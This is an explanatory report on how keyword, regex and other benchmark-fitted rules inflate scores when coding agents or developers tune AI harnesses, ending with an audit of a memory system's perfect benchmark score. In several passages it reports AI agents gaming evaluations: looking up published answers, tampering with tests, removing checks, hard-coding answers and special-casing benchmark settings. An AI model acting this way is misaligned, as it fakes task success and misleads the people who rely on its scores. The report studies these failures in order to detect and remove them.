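# Keyword and regex rules in systems tuned to a benchmark: how they imitate understanding, and how to find and remove them

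## What it means for a rule to stand in for understanding

A surface rule is code or prompt text that makes a decision based on the form of an input (a word, a pattern, a position) when the task requires understanding its meaning. Such rules tend to accumulate in question-answering systems that people or coding agents repeatedly edit to raise a score on a fixed set of questions. The rules work on those questions, so the score rises just as it would if the system understood more.

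Take an invented assistant that answers questions about its owner's diary. The owner watered the ferns on 3, 10 and 17 May and made a note each time. Earlier steps of the program have found the three notes and sorted them from oldest to newest. Three lines then choose the answer:

```python
if re.search(r"\blast\b", question):
    return notes[-1].date    # the newest note
return notes[0].date         # otherwise the oldest
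```

The test question is "When did I last water the ferns?" The code finds the word "last", takes the newest note and returns 17 May, which is correct. If the question is instead "What is the most recent date on which I watered the ferns?", the code finds no "last" and returns 3 May. The rule can also apply when it shouldn't. If the diary has a March note about buying a pair of boots and a September note about repairing them, the question "When did I buy the boots that should last ten years?" contains "last", so the program answers September instead of March.

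"Last" is this rule's trigger, the word or pattern that activates a surface rule. If every test question about a latest event uses that word, and no other question does, these three lines score as well as a program that can tell what "latest" means.

### The parts of a tuned system

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. A regular expression, or regex, is a compact notation for a pattern of characters. For example, `\blast\b` matches "last" only as a whole word, so it skips "plaster". A keyword list is simpler, just a set of words or phrases that a program looks for. Replacing the regex with the list "last", "latest", "most recent" would catch the second fern question but still miss "Since when have the ferns gone without water?"

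A stop-word list contains words that a program removes before it compares texts, usually frequent ones such as "the", "of" and "is". Removing them does little harm in a simple search by topic, but if the list includes "to" and "from", "trains to Oslo" and "trains from Oslo" become the same query. A developer who adds "project" to the list because that word pulled up the wrong note on one test question has fitted the list to that question.

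An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. A program can use embeddings to match "most recent" with "last", although the two share no words. But a similarity cut-off of 0.83, chosen because it separates right notes from wrong ones on forty known questions, may work only on those questions, just as a keyword may.

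All of these belong to the harness, everything around a fixed language model that shapes its work: prompts, tools, memory, retrieval (fetching relevant texts) and control code. Until recently, developers mostly improved harnesses by hand, reading logs of failed runs and revising the code (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*). Developers now often leave this work to an optimising agent, a language model that edits a system's code or prompts in a loop and keeps the edits that raise a score.

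Careful researchers divide the benchmark into three sets to limit what the optimising agent can see. The search set holds the questions whose results the agent sees while it edits. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent rewrites harnesses, and its only feedback comes from these questions and the logs of the runs on them. Results on the validation set determine whether an edit is accepted, but the agent does not see the set's contents. The held-out set is not used until tuning has ended. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 35 search questions, 18 validation questions and 124 held-out questions for LiveMath, a multiple-choice benchmark of research-level mathematics.

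*HarnessCompass* (2026) uses a simpler, two-part division. It tunes a harness on 50 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real Python software problems, and holds out the other 450. Scores on the 50 tasks are used to track the tuning's progress, while the held-out tasks are used to check whether the improvement carries over. Wang and colleagues criticize several earlier studies of harness tuning for taking feedback from the same benchmarks on which they reported their final results.

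### A working criterion

A mechanism is a surface rule if it would no longer help on a new input that has the same meaning but lacks the regularity it relies on. This test is close to the definition of overfitting used by Ding and colleagues, in which a mechanism overfits if it exploits a pattern specific to the benchmark or the search set. Such a mechanism may stop helping on new cases that keep the task but lack the pattern.

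The fern rule fails, but a pattern that pulls order numbers out of customers' messages passes. Suppose a shop's software issues numbers such as KX-204981. The pattern `KX-\d{6}` (the letters KX, a hyphen and six digits) will find the number however the customer words the rest of the message. Staff need those exact characters to look up the purchase, so the task itself depends on the form of the input. A date pattern passes for much the same reason if it reads dates like "2026-05-17" from a file whose format guarantees that way of writing them. It is much less sound in free text, where people write "the Sunday before last".

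The problem is always the decision based on a regex match, not the regex itself. For example, a regex that finds order numbers becomes part of a surface rule if the shop's program sends every message with an order number to the returns desk because all such messages in the test set were about returns. A surface rule can also be written in plain English, as in the prompt line "if the question mentions a holiday, answer from the newest note".

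*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information needed to solve the task from regularities that happen to appear in one release of a benchmark. On a multiple-choice test, for example, a harness that writes "Answer: X" so that the scoring program can read the reply has adapted to the test's interface, while one that prefers option C because it is often correct is using a shortcut.

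Their example from OfficeQA is less obvious. The benchmark's questions are about US Treasury bulletins, and many depend on whether a figure is in thousands or millions. An instruction to keep an explicit unit with every number uses information in the documents. But in the benchmark's 697 documents, 95.2% of unit statements come directly before a table, so a harness could also look for the unit in the line above the table. A different text conversion of the same bulletins might put the unit elsewhere. Looking for it above the table would be a benchmark-wide rule, useful even on held-out questions, whereas a rule that acts only on the word "ferns" is question-specific.

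Someone has to judge what counts as the same task and what the deployment guarantees. If a deployment guarantees the name and position of a field in a tool's output, Zhu and colleagues treat code that reads the field as relying on an "interface contract", not as a shortcut. They do count code as a shortcut if it relies on the order of the fields, which no interface guarantees. The same line of code can therefore be sound in one product and a surface rule in another. Whether to keep a rule is a separate question, since even a crude one may be useful enough to keep.

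### Inflated scores with other causes

A score can be too high even if the harness contains no surface rule. The model's training data may have included the benchmark's questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. The answers are then stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and cleaning the harness won't remove them.

An agent with tools can also look up the answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. CAISI had searched its own test logs for cheating. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* includes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5, given a hacking exercise, downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for the secret string and submitted that. Another OpenAI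 model, o3, fetched newer versions of the software it was supposed to repair and read how somebody else had fixed the fault. This can happen even when the benchmark questions are newer than the model, so it is a separate problem from having the answers in the training data. NIST's *Background* reports that model performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks.

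Models can also tamper with the tests or the scoring code. The evaluation group METR observed models doing this in early 2025, and they often succeeded. In CAISI's logs, the models' attempts to edit the test files of SWE-bench Verified failed because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

Some of CAISI's cases resemble surface rules. On 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests without a general repair, by removing checks from the code or adding special logic for the test cases. NIST classes this as grader gaming, which means satisfying the automatic scorer but not the intended task. But special logic for known test cases does not change the tests themselves, and it fails the criterion in the same way as the fern rule. The difference is that o4-mini put the logic into its answer to a single task, while an optimising agent puts its rules into the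 system that answers all of them.

Each cause of a suspicious score leaves evidence in a different place. The transcript of a run shows look-up, and comparing the test files from before and after the run shows tampering. Surface rules are in the harness's code and prompts. Training contamination is the hardest to detect because the evidence is in the training data, which a model's user seldom has.

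### From Clever Hans to harness code

Shortcuts of this sort are much older than language models. In the early 1900s, a German horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. By 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had shown that Hans was reacting to his questioners, who unconsciously tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when he reached it. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst found the cue by removing it while leaving the arithmetic unchanged. A rewording test uses the same idea, comparing scores on original questions with scores on versions that have the same meaning and answer but different wording or layout.

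Machine learning had a case like Clever Hans in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed premises to paid workers, who wrote the hypotheses. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right on 67% of SNLI, where always giving the most common label would be right on 34%. On MultiNLI it was right on about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

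The workers' habits explained much of this. To write a contradiction quickly, they often added a negation, so words like "nobody" and "never" predicted the label. To write something that followed from the premise, they made the premise vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that did see the premise on the questions their classifier had got wrong without it. The best model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on all of SNLI to 72.7% on these questions.

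*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same giveaways in inference datasets written by language models. They also persist in the older SNLI dataset, where *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not" and "nobody" still top the list of words that signal a contradiction.

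In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models judged a premise to imply a hypothesis whenever it contained all the hypothesis's words. This rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor", which implies "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not imply that hypothesis. MultiNLI's training data held 2,158 examples that supported the rule and only 261 that contradicted it, so training did little to discourage it. To test for the rule, they built HANS, a test set with thousands of examples of both kinds. Four models with high scores on MultiNLI were nearly always right on the examples where the rule gave the correct answer. On the others, most of their accuracies were below 10%, when guessing would have given 50%.

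*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave these rules their current name, shortcuts. It defines them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Its examples include an image classifier that recognised cows by the grass under them, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. The paper also points out that a test set drawn in the same way as the training data cannot separate a shortcut from the intended rule, because both give the right answers there.

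In all the machine cases, the shortcut was in the trained weights. Nobody had written "if the hypothesis contains 'nobody', answer contradiction", so researchers had to infer the rule from patterns of error. Zhu and colleagues note that an agent that edits a harness can now write the shortcut down. Ding and colleagues give an extreme case from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The optimising agent expanded a harness from 66 lines of code to 503, with regexes that parsed the instructions and a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object. The expanded harness completed every task in the search set without ever calling the language model.

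The same shortcut can be written in several forms. In 21 of LiveMath's 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and this option is the right answer each time. Ding and colleagues ran three tuning programs on the benchmark, and all three found this pattern. One wrote code that matched the option's wording and returned that option before the question reached the model. Another made the option the default choice in an advice document for the model. The third put a rule about it in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any question.

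A developer can inspect a written rule more directly than a learned one. They can read it, trace it to the question that prompted it, and perform an ablation, which means switching off one part of a system to measure what it contributes. But reading a rule does not always show that it was fitted to a benchmark. The rule in the system prompt told the model to choose the special option if a stronger true statement existed, which sounds like ordinary mathematical advice. Ding and colleagues attributed that harness's entire gain on the search set, 48.6 percentage points, to overfitting.

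## How a tuning loop arrives at keyword and regex rules

In each pass of a tuning loop, a program runs the system on the search set, shows the optimising agent the questions the system got wrong, lets the agent edit the code and scores the new version. The program keeps the edit if the score has risen. Otherwise it restores the old version and the agent tries something else.

```python
best = score(system, search_set)
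for attempt in range(100):
    failures = wrong_answers(system, search_set)
    candidate = agent.edit(system, failures)
    new = score(candidate, search_set)
    if new > best:
        system, best = candidate, new   # keep the edit
```

Suppose the diary assistant starts with one line that always returns the oldest note, and gets 300 of 500 questions right. One failure is "When did I last water the ferns?" The agent reads the question, the wrong answer (3 May) and the right one (17 May), and adds the lines that look for "last". The score rises to 304, because the edit also fixes three other questions that contain "last" and ask about the latest event. The edit passes the only test in the loop, `new > best`.

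Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a simple example of such a loop. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, and the score measures how well the trained model predicts text held back from training. The data preparation and scoring code is in a separate file that nobody changes, and a person writes the agent's instructions in a third file. Each training run lasts five minutes, so the agent completes about 100 experiments in a night.

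Many of the improvements such a loop finds are real. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy let an agent run 700 experiments over two days, and that it found 20 improvements that also made a larger model train 11% faster. But in simonpure's Hacker News thread about the project, a reader noticed that the last "kept improvement" on Karpathy's chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. A seed only determines which random numbers a run uses, so the loop had kept a change that scored better by luck.

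People soon applied the same loop to text-processing code. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, used it to build a program that identifies recited Quran verses from a noisy speech-recognition transcript. They gave two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the same instructions and 258 recordings, and ran each agent three times. The failure report printed the correct verse numbers for every mistake.

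All six runs arrived at the same general method and had similar errors after about 13 experiments. Claude Code stopped there, with errors between 0.062 and 0.088 on a scale where an empty program gets 2.0. Codex continued and reduced its errors to between 0.005 and 0.010. Its final programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, including a table entry that matched one garbled transcript to its answer, while Claude Code's programs contained none. The instructions did not forbid hard-coding verse numbers.

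Askarbekuly and colleagues then removed the correct answers from the failure reports, held back 107 recordings, told the agents about this and isolated the runs from one another. Codex stopped hardcoding verse numbers. Because all four changes were made at once, the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Why surface rules win

The agent could have fixed the fern failure more generally, for example by asking a language model which notes a question refers to. But that would add the cost and delay of a model call to every question. It would also change how the system handles the 300 questions it already gets right, and some of those might then fail. Since a model's answers can vary between runs, a real gain of two or three questions might be hard to distinguish from random variation.

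The regex takes a minute to write and a few microseconds to run, and it gives the same result every time. It fixes the visible failure immediately and doesn't affect questions that lack the word "last". A loop that compares scores will therefore tend to select it, even if the general repair would improve results more on new questions.

A developer may also want code that takes little compute to run. Doug Turnbull, a search consultant who publishes as SoftwareDoug (2025), tested product search on a dataset from Amazon. Plain keyword search scored 0.30 on NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 of how close to the top the relevant results appear. A GPT-5 agent that ran the searches itself reached 0.39, but used about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) per query. Ranking code that an agent had written in advance reached 0.35 without calling a model.

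Turnbull's patent parser (2026) was meant to extract abstracts from PDF files, where line breaks sometimes split words. He had Claude Code add patents to the parser's tests and revise the parser until every test passed. One of the parser's rules joins the last word of a line to the first word of the next if the first has three or four letters, the second has four to seven, and together they have 8 to 11. This rule correctly joins "effi" and "ciency", but it would also turn "from" and "steel" into "fromsteel".

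A tuning loop can produce such rules without anyone asking for them. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) told three leading models to speed up small programs for graphics chips and to make them work for any settings. In 53 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the settings that the loop measured. In 16 of these, the gain did not carry over to a setting held back until the end, and Gallego traced nine of the 16 to code tuned for the measured settings. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, wrote a fast path for the case `d == 2`, which it described as "the benchmark case". This condition triggers the fast path just as the word "last" triggers a keyword rule. The program became eight times faster when d was 2 but 10% slower than the original when d was 3.

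Keyword and regex rules often come late in a run, when the general fixes have run out. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) found that in public logs of loops that improve machine-learning code, 70% of edits helped in the first two iterations and 43% from the sixth onwards. In the Quran experiment, Codex gained most of its lead after Claude Code had stopped.

*How an autonomous coding loop gamed its own validation* (Oak, 2026) describes agents working to improve a program that predicts the winners of tennis matches. The program was scored on 942 recent matches by ROC-AUC, on which coin tossing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. In 11 iterations, sensible additions such as better use of players' records on clay and grass raised the score from 0.7454 to 0.7609. In iteration 22, an agent added separate models for named tournaments, including Delray Beach and Rio de Janeiro, which raised the score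 by almost 0.01. By iteration 33, the program contained 122 fixed corrections to its own predictions, most of which applied to a specific tournament or a specific round of one, and the score was 0.8523.

Oak found many of the edits defensible individually. The test data had perhaps five matches from Delray Beach, yet a special model for that tournament seemed reasonable because courts and climates differ between tournaments. After he closed the loopholes, the score levelled off at 0.7611 over about 200 further iterations, almost exactly where it had been after the first 11.

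### The selection arithmetic

Even a worthless rule can raise a score by chance. Suppose an agent tries 20 worthless rules on 500 questions. Each rule changes the results on a different set of ten questions, and each change is equally likely to make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. On average, a rule gains five correct answers and loses five, so the expected gain from keeping all 20 is zero.

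The loop keeps only the rules with a net gain. With ten tosses, a rule has a 37.7% chance of a net gain, the same chance of a net loss, and a 24.6% chance of a tie. The rules it keeps gain 3.26 answers on average, and the rest have no effect on the score because the loop undoes them. Each rule tried therefore adds an average of 0.377 × 3.26 = 1.23 correct answers. Twenty rules add about 25, or 4.9 percentage points, and leave seven or eight worthless rules in the code. On new questions the outcomes are random again, so the expected gain is zero. Trying 40 rules instead of 20 doubles the false gain to 9.8 points.

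An agent that reads a failure before writing a rule produces a larger false gain, because the rule is certain to fix the question the agent read. If each of its 20 rules fixes one such question and changes nine other answers by coin toss, the expected false gain rises to about 35 answers, or 6.9 points.

The agent can also narrow the trigger until the rule affects only the failed question. Twenty such rules add exactly 20 correct answers, slightly fewer than in the random case, but the loop accepts every rule, and the agent can continue until no failures are left. For the diary assistant, 200 narrow rules would raise the score from 300 to 500 out of 500, still with no gain on new questions. The run would also look like excellent work, because it would have none of the rejected edits that might make somebody suspicious of random rules.

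The same arithmetic applies to numerical settings. In *I Ran 60 Autoresearch Experiments on a Production Search Algorithm*, Hoberman had Claude Code tune the ranking of a search system for outdoor articles, using 20 hand-labelled queries to score each edit. The loop kept 3 of 44 edits. Two raised the weights for different types of query and the third changed the scoring formula, so none was a keyword rule. The share of relevant results in the top 12 rose from 62.9% to 65.0%, or five more relevant results in 240 places. With so few queries and no held-out set, the gain could be a real improvement or the result of keeping the three luckiest edits.

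Hoberman also ran 16 experiments on the prompt that extracts keywords from each query. The first two appeared to help, until he discovered that the program was reusing stored results from the old prompt. When he cleared them, the improvement disappeared.

### Turnbull's search ranker

An obvious defence is to judge each edit on a hidden validation set. Turnbull adopted this after his product-search experiment. He had first told the agent in its prompt that overfitting was bad, and the resulting code scored 0.33 on one set of 100 queries and 0.24 on another. In his May 2026 lab notes, he used a validation set from the start.

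The task was MSMarco, a benchmark of search questions over 8.84 million short passages. The starting program was BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks a passage higher the more of the question's words it contains, giving rare words extra weight and adjusting for passage length. Turnbull used a random sample of 650,000 passages, which he called minimarco, to make scoring quick. Of the benchmark's 6,980 development questions, 543 still had their correct passage in the sample.

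The agent, running on GPT-5.5, had two main tools. One let it try an edit and see how the result changed on each training question. (In this report's terms, Turnbull's training questions are a search set.) The other let it ask to save an edit, which a gate then scored on the validation questions and rejected unless the score rose by at least 0.002. When the agent ran out of ideas, a new round started from the saved code, with the logs of earlier rounds available. Turnbull ran eight rounds.

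Eriksen and Thoresen repeated the experiment at the search company Vespa and reported the results in *Re-autoresearching MSMARCO BM25, on Vespa*. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, in which a question earns 1 if its correct passage comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if the passage is not in the top ten. On minimarco the score rose steadily, from 0.491 to 0.535. On the full benchmark it rose about a fifth as much, from 0.190 to 0.199, mostly in the first round, and then levelled off.

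The reason was partly visible in the code. The agent had written a stop-word list, applied only to longer questions. Most of the words on it were ordinary ones like "what", "is", "how" and "the". About 72% of the benchmark's questions have a form like "what is X", so ignoring such words also helps on the full benchmark, though it would help much less for a shop whose customers type "red shoes". But the list also contained "medicin" and "vacat", the program's stems for "medicine" and "vacation". Ignoring those words apparently helped on the sample. Eriksen and Thoresen also found an odd condition that made an exception if the second word was "can" or "invent".

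Eriksen and Thoresen's own results are evidence that the lost gain was not due only to the smaller collection, where the correct passage competes with far fewer others. They restricted the edits to settings and ready-made ranking features in Vespa's software, such as how close together the question's words appear in a passage. Their hand-steered version kept 80% of its gain on the full benchmark, and a version that an agent tuned on its own kept 99%. They were testing their employer's product, though, and they had also made the gate stricter by requiring each edit to win on ten different random selections of questions. The stricter gate may account for some of the retained gain.

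Turnbull presented the result as a lesson about leaking validation data, but he defended the method because "most teams care about one dataset". A company that searches its own documents doesn't need a ranker that works everywhere, and it can reasonably keep a rule that suits those documents. This is a good argument for dropping "what is" from MSMarco questions, but a weaker one for the "vacat" rule, because a company with one dataset still gets new questions every day. Minimarco and the full benchmark are the same dataset in his sense, yet most of the gain on Minimarco disappeared on the full benchmark.

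### What accept-or-reject answers give away

The code could be fitted to the validation questions even though they were hidden. In the selection arithmetic, worthless rules were selected only through the answers "keep" and "reject", which work the same way whether or not anyone can read the questions.

Suppose one hidden question is "how long can I stay in Bali on vacation", and its correct passage is about visas and never uses the word "vacation". The agent has seen the word in a training question and tries adding "vacat" to the stop-word list. The correct passage moves up, the validation score rises, and the gate accepts the edit. The code now contains the fact that ignoring "vacation" helps with the hidden questions. The agent can repeat this with one word after another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about any overall score that repeatedly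 influences which version to keep or when to stop.

The agent could learn somewhat more than yes or no from Turnbull's gate. In the prompt in his slides, *Autoresearch in ranking*, Turnbull suggested that the agent search the logs for edits that had almost reached the 0.002 threshold and try to get them past it. The threshold was also small compared with chance variation. When Eriksen and Thoresen compared versions on 109 questions at a time, chance alone moved the difference by about 0.014 either way, seven times the required gain.

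Competition organisers faced this problem long before coding agents. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) simulates a contestant who submits random yes-or-no answers to a contest with 12,000 items, of which a public leaderboard scores 4,000. The contestant keeps the submissions that score better than chance and combines them. The combined submission does better than chance on the 4,000 scored items but not on the other 8,000.

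In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), a simulated contestant built a prediction from ten columns of data, choosing each because it was the last to make the leaderboard score jump. None of the columns was related to the outcome. The prediction's error was about 0.4 on the leaderboard, but its expected error on the final data was close to 1.

Gallego gives the general worst-case rate. After k accept-or-reject answers about a pool of N questions, a program built to exploit those answers can raise a score above its true value by an amount proportional to √(k/N). This excess doubles with four times as many answers and halves with four times as many questions.

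Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculate the margin of error in measured accuracy when a gate tells the agent only whether each new model beats the best so far. With 50 submissions and seven improvements allowed, the margin has to cover about 14 million possible sequences of answers that end in a seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, the seventh model's true accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its measured accuracy, at 95% confidence. With 500 examples, the same formula gives a margin of almost 15 points. Turnbull had a total of 543 questions to divide between training and validation.

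A validation gate still helps. On the Amazon data, Turnbull combined one with a limit on edit size and a second model that checked for overfitted code. The score on held-out queries rose to 0.351 by round 11, then fell to 0.342 by round 17, although every saved edit had improved the validation score. On WANDS, another product-search dataset, his run without guards produced long, plainly overfitted code, while his guarded run ended with a few lines that merged keyword and embedding results and used no word list.

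Agents can do well with very little feedback. Bertran and colleagues had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, and agents that learned only whether each model was an improvement did at least as well as those that saw full scores. The successful strategies were also easy to describe. A fresh agent could match one language model's performance using a 16-token note that named choices such as the number of layers and the optimiser (the method that adjusts the weights). When the researchers induced overfitting by giving agents the validation data and telling them to maximise the score by any means, fresh agents could no longer reproduce the gains from short notes.

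A capable agent might try ordinary choices of layers and optimisers on any dataset. It would have no reason to make a search engine ignore the words "medicine" and "vacation" unless somebody told it to, and each such word makes the note longer.

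## A worked case: a memory system tuned to a perfect score

MemPalace is an open-source program that stores a person's conversations with AI assistants and finds the relevant ones when needed. It came out in April 2026 with a perfect score on a 500-question benchmark. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that more than 47,000 people starred it on GitHub within two weeks. The developers published a frank log of how they had raised the score (MemPal, 2026), which lists each rule they added, the failures that prompted it and the score that followed.

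### What the score measures

The benchmark, LongMemEval (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tests whether chat assistants remember what users told them. Each question has its own history of past conversations, about 115,000 tokens long in the version MemPalace's developers used. One or a few of these conversations contain the facts needed for the answer, and the rest are unrelated. To make the facts harder to find, Wu and colleagues had a language model play the user and mention them in passing. For example, the simulated user might reveal that they had bought a car by asking for help with car insurance.

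The full test requires an assistant to answer each question, but MemPalace's developers measured only the search that comes before the answer. They used recall at 5, which counts a question as right if at least one of the conversations labelled as evidence is among the first five the program returns. This is the most generous form of recall, as Dey and Viradecha point out. If an answer needs facts from three conversations, finding one is enough. Dey and Viradecha put MemPalace's accuracy on the full task, including the answer, at about 67%.

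### From 96.6% to 99.4%

The first version had no rules. It stored each conversation word for word, computed an embedding for it with a small standard model, and returned the conversations whose embeddings were closest to the question's. It scored 96.6%. Dey and Viradecha credit this result to the embedding model and the unedited text, not to the "wings" and "rooms" into which MemPalace sorts memories. A version that used rooms to adjust the ranking scored 89.4%.

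The developers then made five changes. The last column of the table converts each percentage into a number of questions.

| Version | Change | Recall at 5 | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Plain embedding search | 96.6% | 483 |
| v1 | Keyword overlap | 97.8% | 489 |
| v2 | Date boost | 98.4% | 492 |
| v2 with reranker | A language model reorders the results | 98.8% | 494 |
| v3 with reranker | 16 regex patterns for preferences | 99.4% | 497 |
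| v4 with reranker | Three fixes for three questions | 100% | 500 |

Keyword overlap multiplies a conversation's similarity score by 1 + w × overlap, where w is a fixed weight. Suppose overlap is the share of the question's keywords that appear in the conversation. If w is 0.3 and half the keywords appear, the score rises by 15%. This helps when the question and the conversation share an exact term such as "PostgreSQL" (a database program), which embeddings can fail to distinguish from related terms. The date boost favours conversations from around the time the question asks about, such as "last month". Both changes use information that many questions contain, although the date boost depends on the program recognising the user's wording for the time.

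The reranker is a small language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku. It reads the question and the top-ranked conversations, then moves the most relevant one up. It's the only part of the system that reads a question and a conversation together.

The 16 patterns match phrases people use to state preferences, such as "I usually prefer" and "I don't like". When a stored conversation contains one of these phrases, the program adds an extra note to the index, beginning "User has mentioned:". In the MemPal log's example, a user says "I find Postgres more reliable in my experience". The note records that the user finds Postgres more reliable, which is closer to a later question about the user's preferred database. A user who says "Postgres has never let me down" expresses much the same preference but probably wouldn't trigger any of the patterns.

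According to the log, every pattern came from a failure found in the files of wrong answers. But plain embedding search had missed only two of the 30 preference questions, and one of these still failed after the developers had added all 16 patterns. So the patterns can have fixed at most one of those two misses, and the rest of the three-question gain must have another source. The developers also began to index the assistant's messages, which may explain the rest, though they logged that change as a fix for a different type of question.

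According to the log, the patterns came from "manual analysis of the miss cases". The log doesn't include the name of whoever wrote the code. The makers said at launch that they had created MemPalace with Claude, so a person, a coding agent or both may have written the rules.

### Three fixes for three questions

The developers had also built a separate version that sorted conversations by topic, and with a reranker it too scored 99.4%. They compared the two versions' failures, found the three questions that both had missed, and wrote a fix for each.

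In one question, the user quotes 'sexual compulsions', one of five terms the assistant had suggested for certain behaviours, and asks for the other four. The question's wording appears on the results page of Hindsight, another memory system. Conversations are ranked by the distance between their embeddings and the question's, with the smallest distance first. The fix finds any quoted phrase in a question and cuts the distance of every conversation containing that phrase by 60%. A conversation at 0.90 moves to 0.36 and overtakes every conversation between those values that lacks the phrase. The right conversation went from unranked to first place.

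Quotation marks trigger this fix. If the user writes "You gave me five terms for that, and sexual compulsions was one of them. What were the others?", the program has no quoted phrase to search for. Still, this is the easiest of the three fixes to defend, because web search engines have long treated quotation marks as a request for an exact phrase, and someone who quotes a phrase probably remembers it.

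The second question was about an event involving a ukulele and someone called Rachel. The developers concluded that the embedding model gave too little weight to people's names. Their fix picks out capitalised proper nouns in the question and cuts the distance of conversations that mention them by 40%, which moved the right conversation to second place. But many people type to chatbots without capitals, and the rule would miss the name in "What did I do with rachel two months ago?" It would also fail if the user wrote "my ukulele friend" instead of her name.

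The third fix applies to the stored conversations instead of the question. In the question, which also appears in Hindsight, a user feels nostalgic and wonders whether to attend a high school reunion. A good reply should draw on the user's happy memories of school. In the relevant conversation, the user had said "I still remember the happy high school experiences" and mentioned the debate team. The developers added "I still remember", "I used to", "growing up" and "when I was in high school" to the preference patterns. The program now writes a note about the debate team and happy school days, and the conversation ranks third.

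A test has to reword the conversation to avoid triggering this rule. "My school years were happy, mostly thanks to the debate team" contains none of these phrases, so the program writes no note. If only the question were reworded, the note would remain, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the program had understood the memory. The patterns can also match by accident. "The brush I used to paint the fence is ruined" contains "I used to", although it describes a brush, not an old habit.

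### "Teaching to the test"

All 500 questions now counted as right. According to the MemPal log, the last step "is teaching to the test" because the developers designed the fixes around three known failures, and the perfect score shows only that the fixes work on those questions. The log also records that the developers couldn't tell whether the fixes would help or hurt on new questions, because they had measured on the questions they had tuned on.

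In April, an independent researcher published an audit of the project's benchmark claims. Dey and Viradecha report that the maintainers accepted its criticisms and withdrew the disputed numbers. On MemPalace's GitHub front page, the developers now lead with 96.6% and explain that they reached the last 0.6% by inspecting specific wrong answers.

In the log, the developers exempt the earlier changes from this criticism. They call the steps from 96.6% to 99.4% honest improvements because each responded to a category of failures and not to a particular question. Those rules were indeed meant to be more general. But the developers found the categories by reading wrong answers from the same 500 questions they used to measure every improvement, and a rule written for a category with two failures is not much different from a rule written for those two questions.

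### Do the fixes generalise?

To remedy this, the developers randomly split the benchmark into 50 questions for tuning and 450 held-out questions. They ran v4 on the 450, reported 98.4%, and concluded in the log that the fixes were "real, not overfit". MemPalace's *Benchmarks* page repeats the number and adds that it confirms "the improvements generalize".

The developers drew the split after writing the fixes. The result files' names date the perfect run to the morning of 25 March 2026 and the held-out run to shortly after midnight on the 26th. The front page describes v4 as "tuned on 50 dev", meaning the 50 tuning questions, and Dey and Viradecha repeat this. But according to the log, the three fixes came from failures among all 500 questions, and the developers had tuned v1, v2 and v3 on the full set as well. The 450 held-out questions had therefore already been used for tuning, although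 nobody had scored them as a separate group.

The three tuned questions are probably among them. The log doesn't list the 450, but its breakdown by type allows an estimate. The held-out set has 54 of the 56 questions about what the assistant said, 124 of the 133 about time and 25 of the 30 about preferences. Each of these types includes one of the tuned questions. If the draw was random, the probability that all three are in the held-out set is 54/56 × 124/133 × 25/30, or about 75%. The probability that none of them is there is about 1 in 2,500. (Anyone checking this against the split file should know that the log has swapped the ID numbers of the quoted-phrase and reunion questions. Hindsight's pages show them the other way round.)

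The held-out run scored 98.4% without a reranker. The fair comparison is with v2, the last version in the table without a reranker, which also scored 98.4%. In the log, v3 without a reranker is also in "the 98.4% range". The log's gap of only 1.6 points is between the held-out run and the perfect run, which used a reranker. On these figures, the held-out run shows no gain from the 16 patterns and the three fixes.

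Even the 98.4% score is uncertain, because the log records 442 correct answers out of 450, which is 98.2%. A score of 98.4% would need 443. Version 4 therefore missed seven or eight of the 450 questions. Version 2 missed eight of all 500, and a random 450 would include about seven of those misses.

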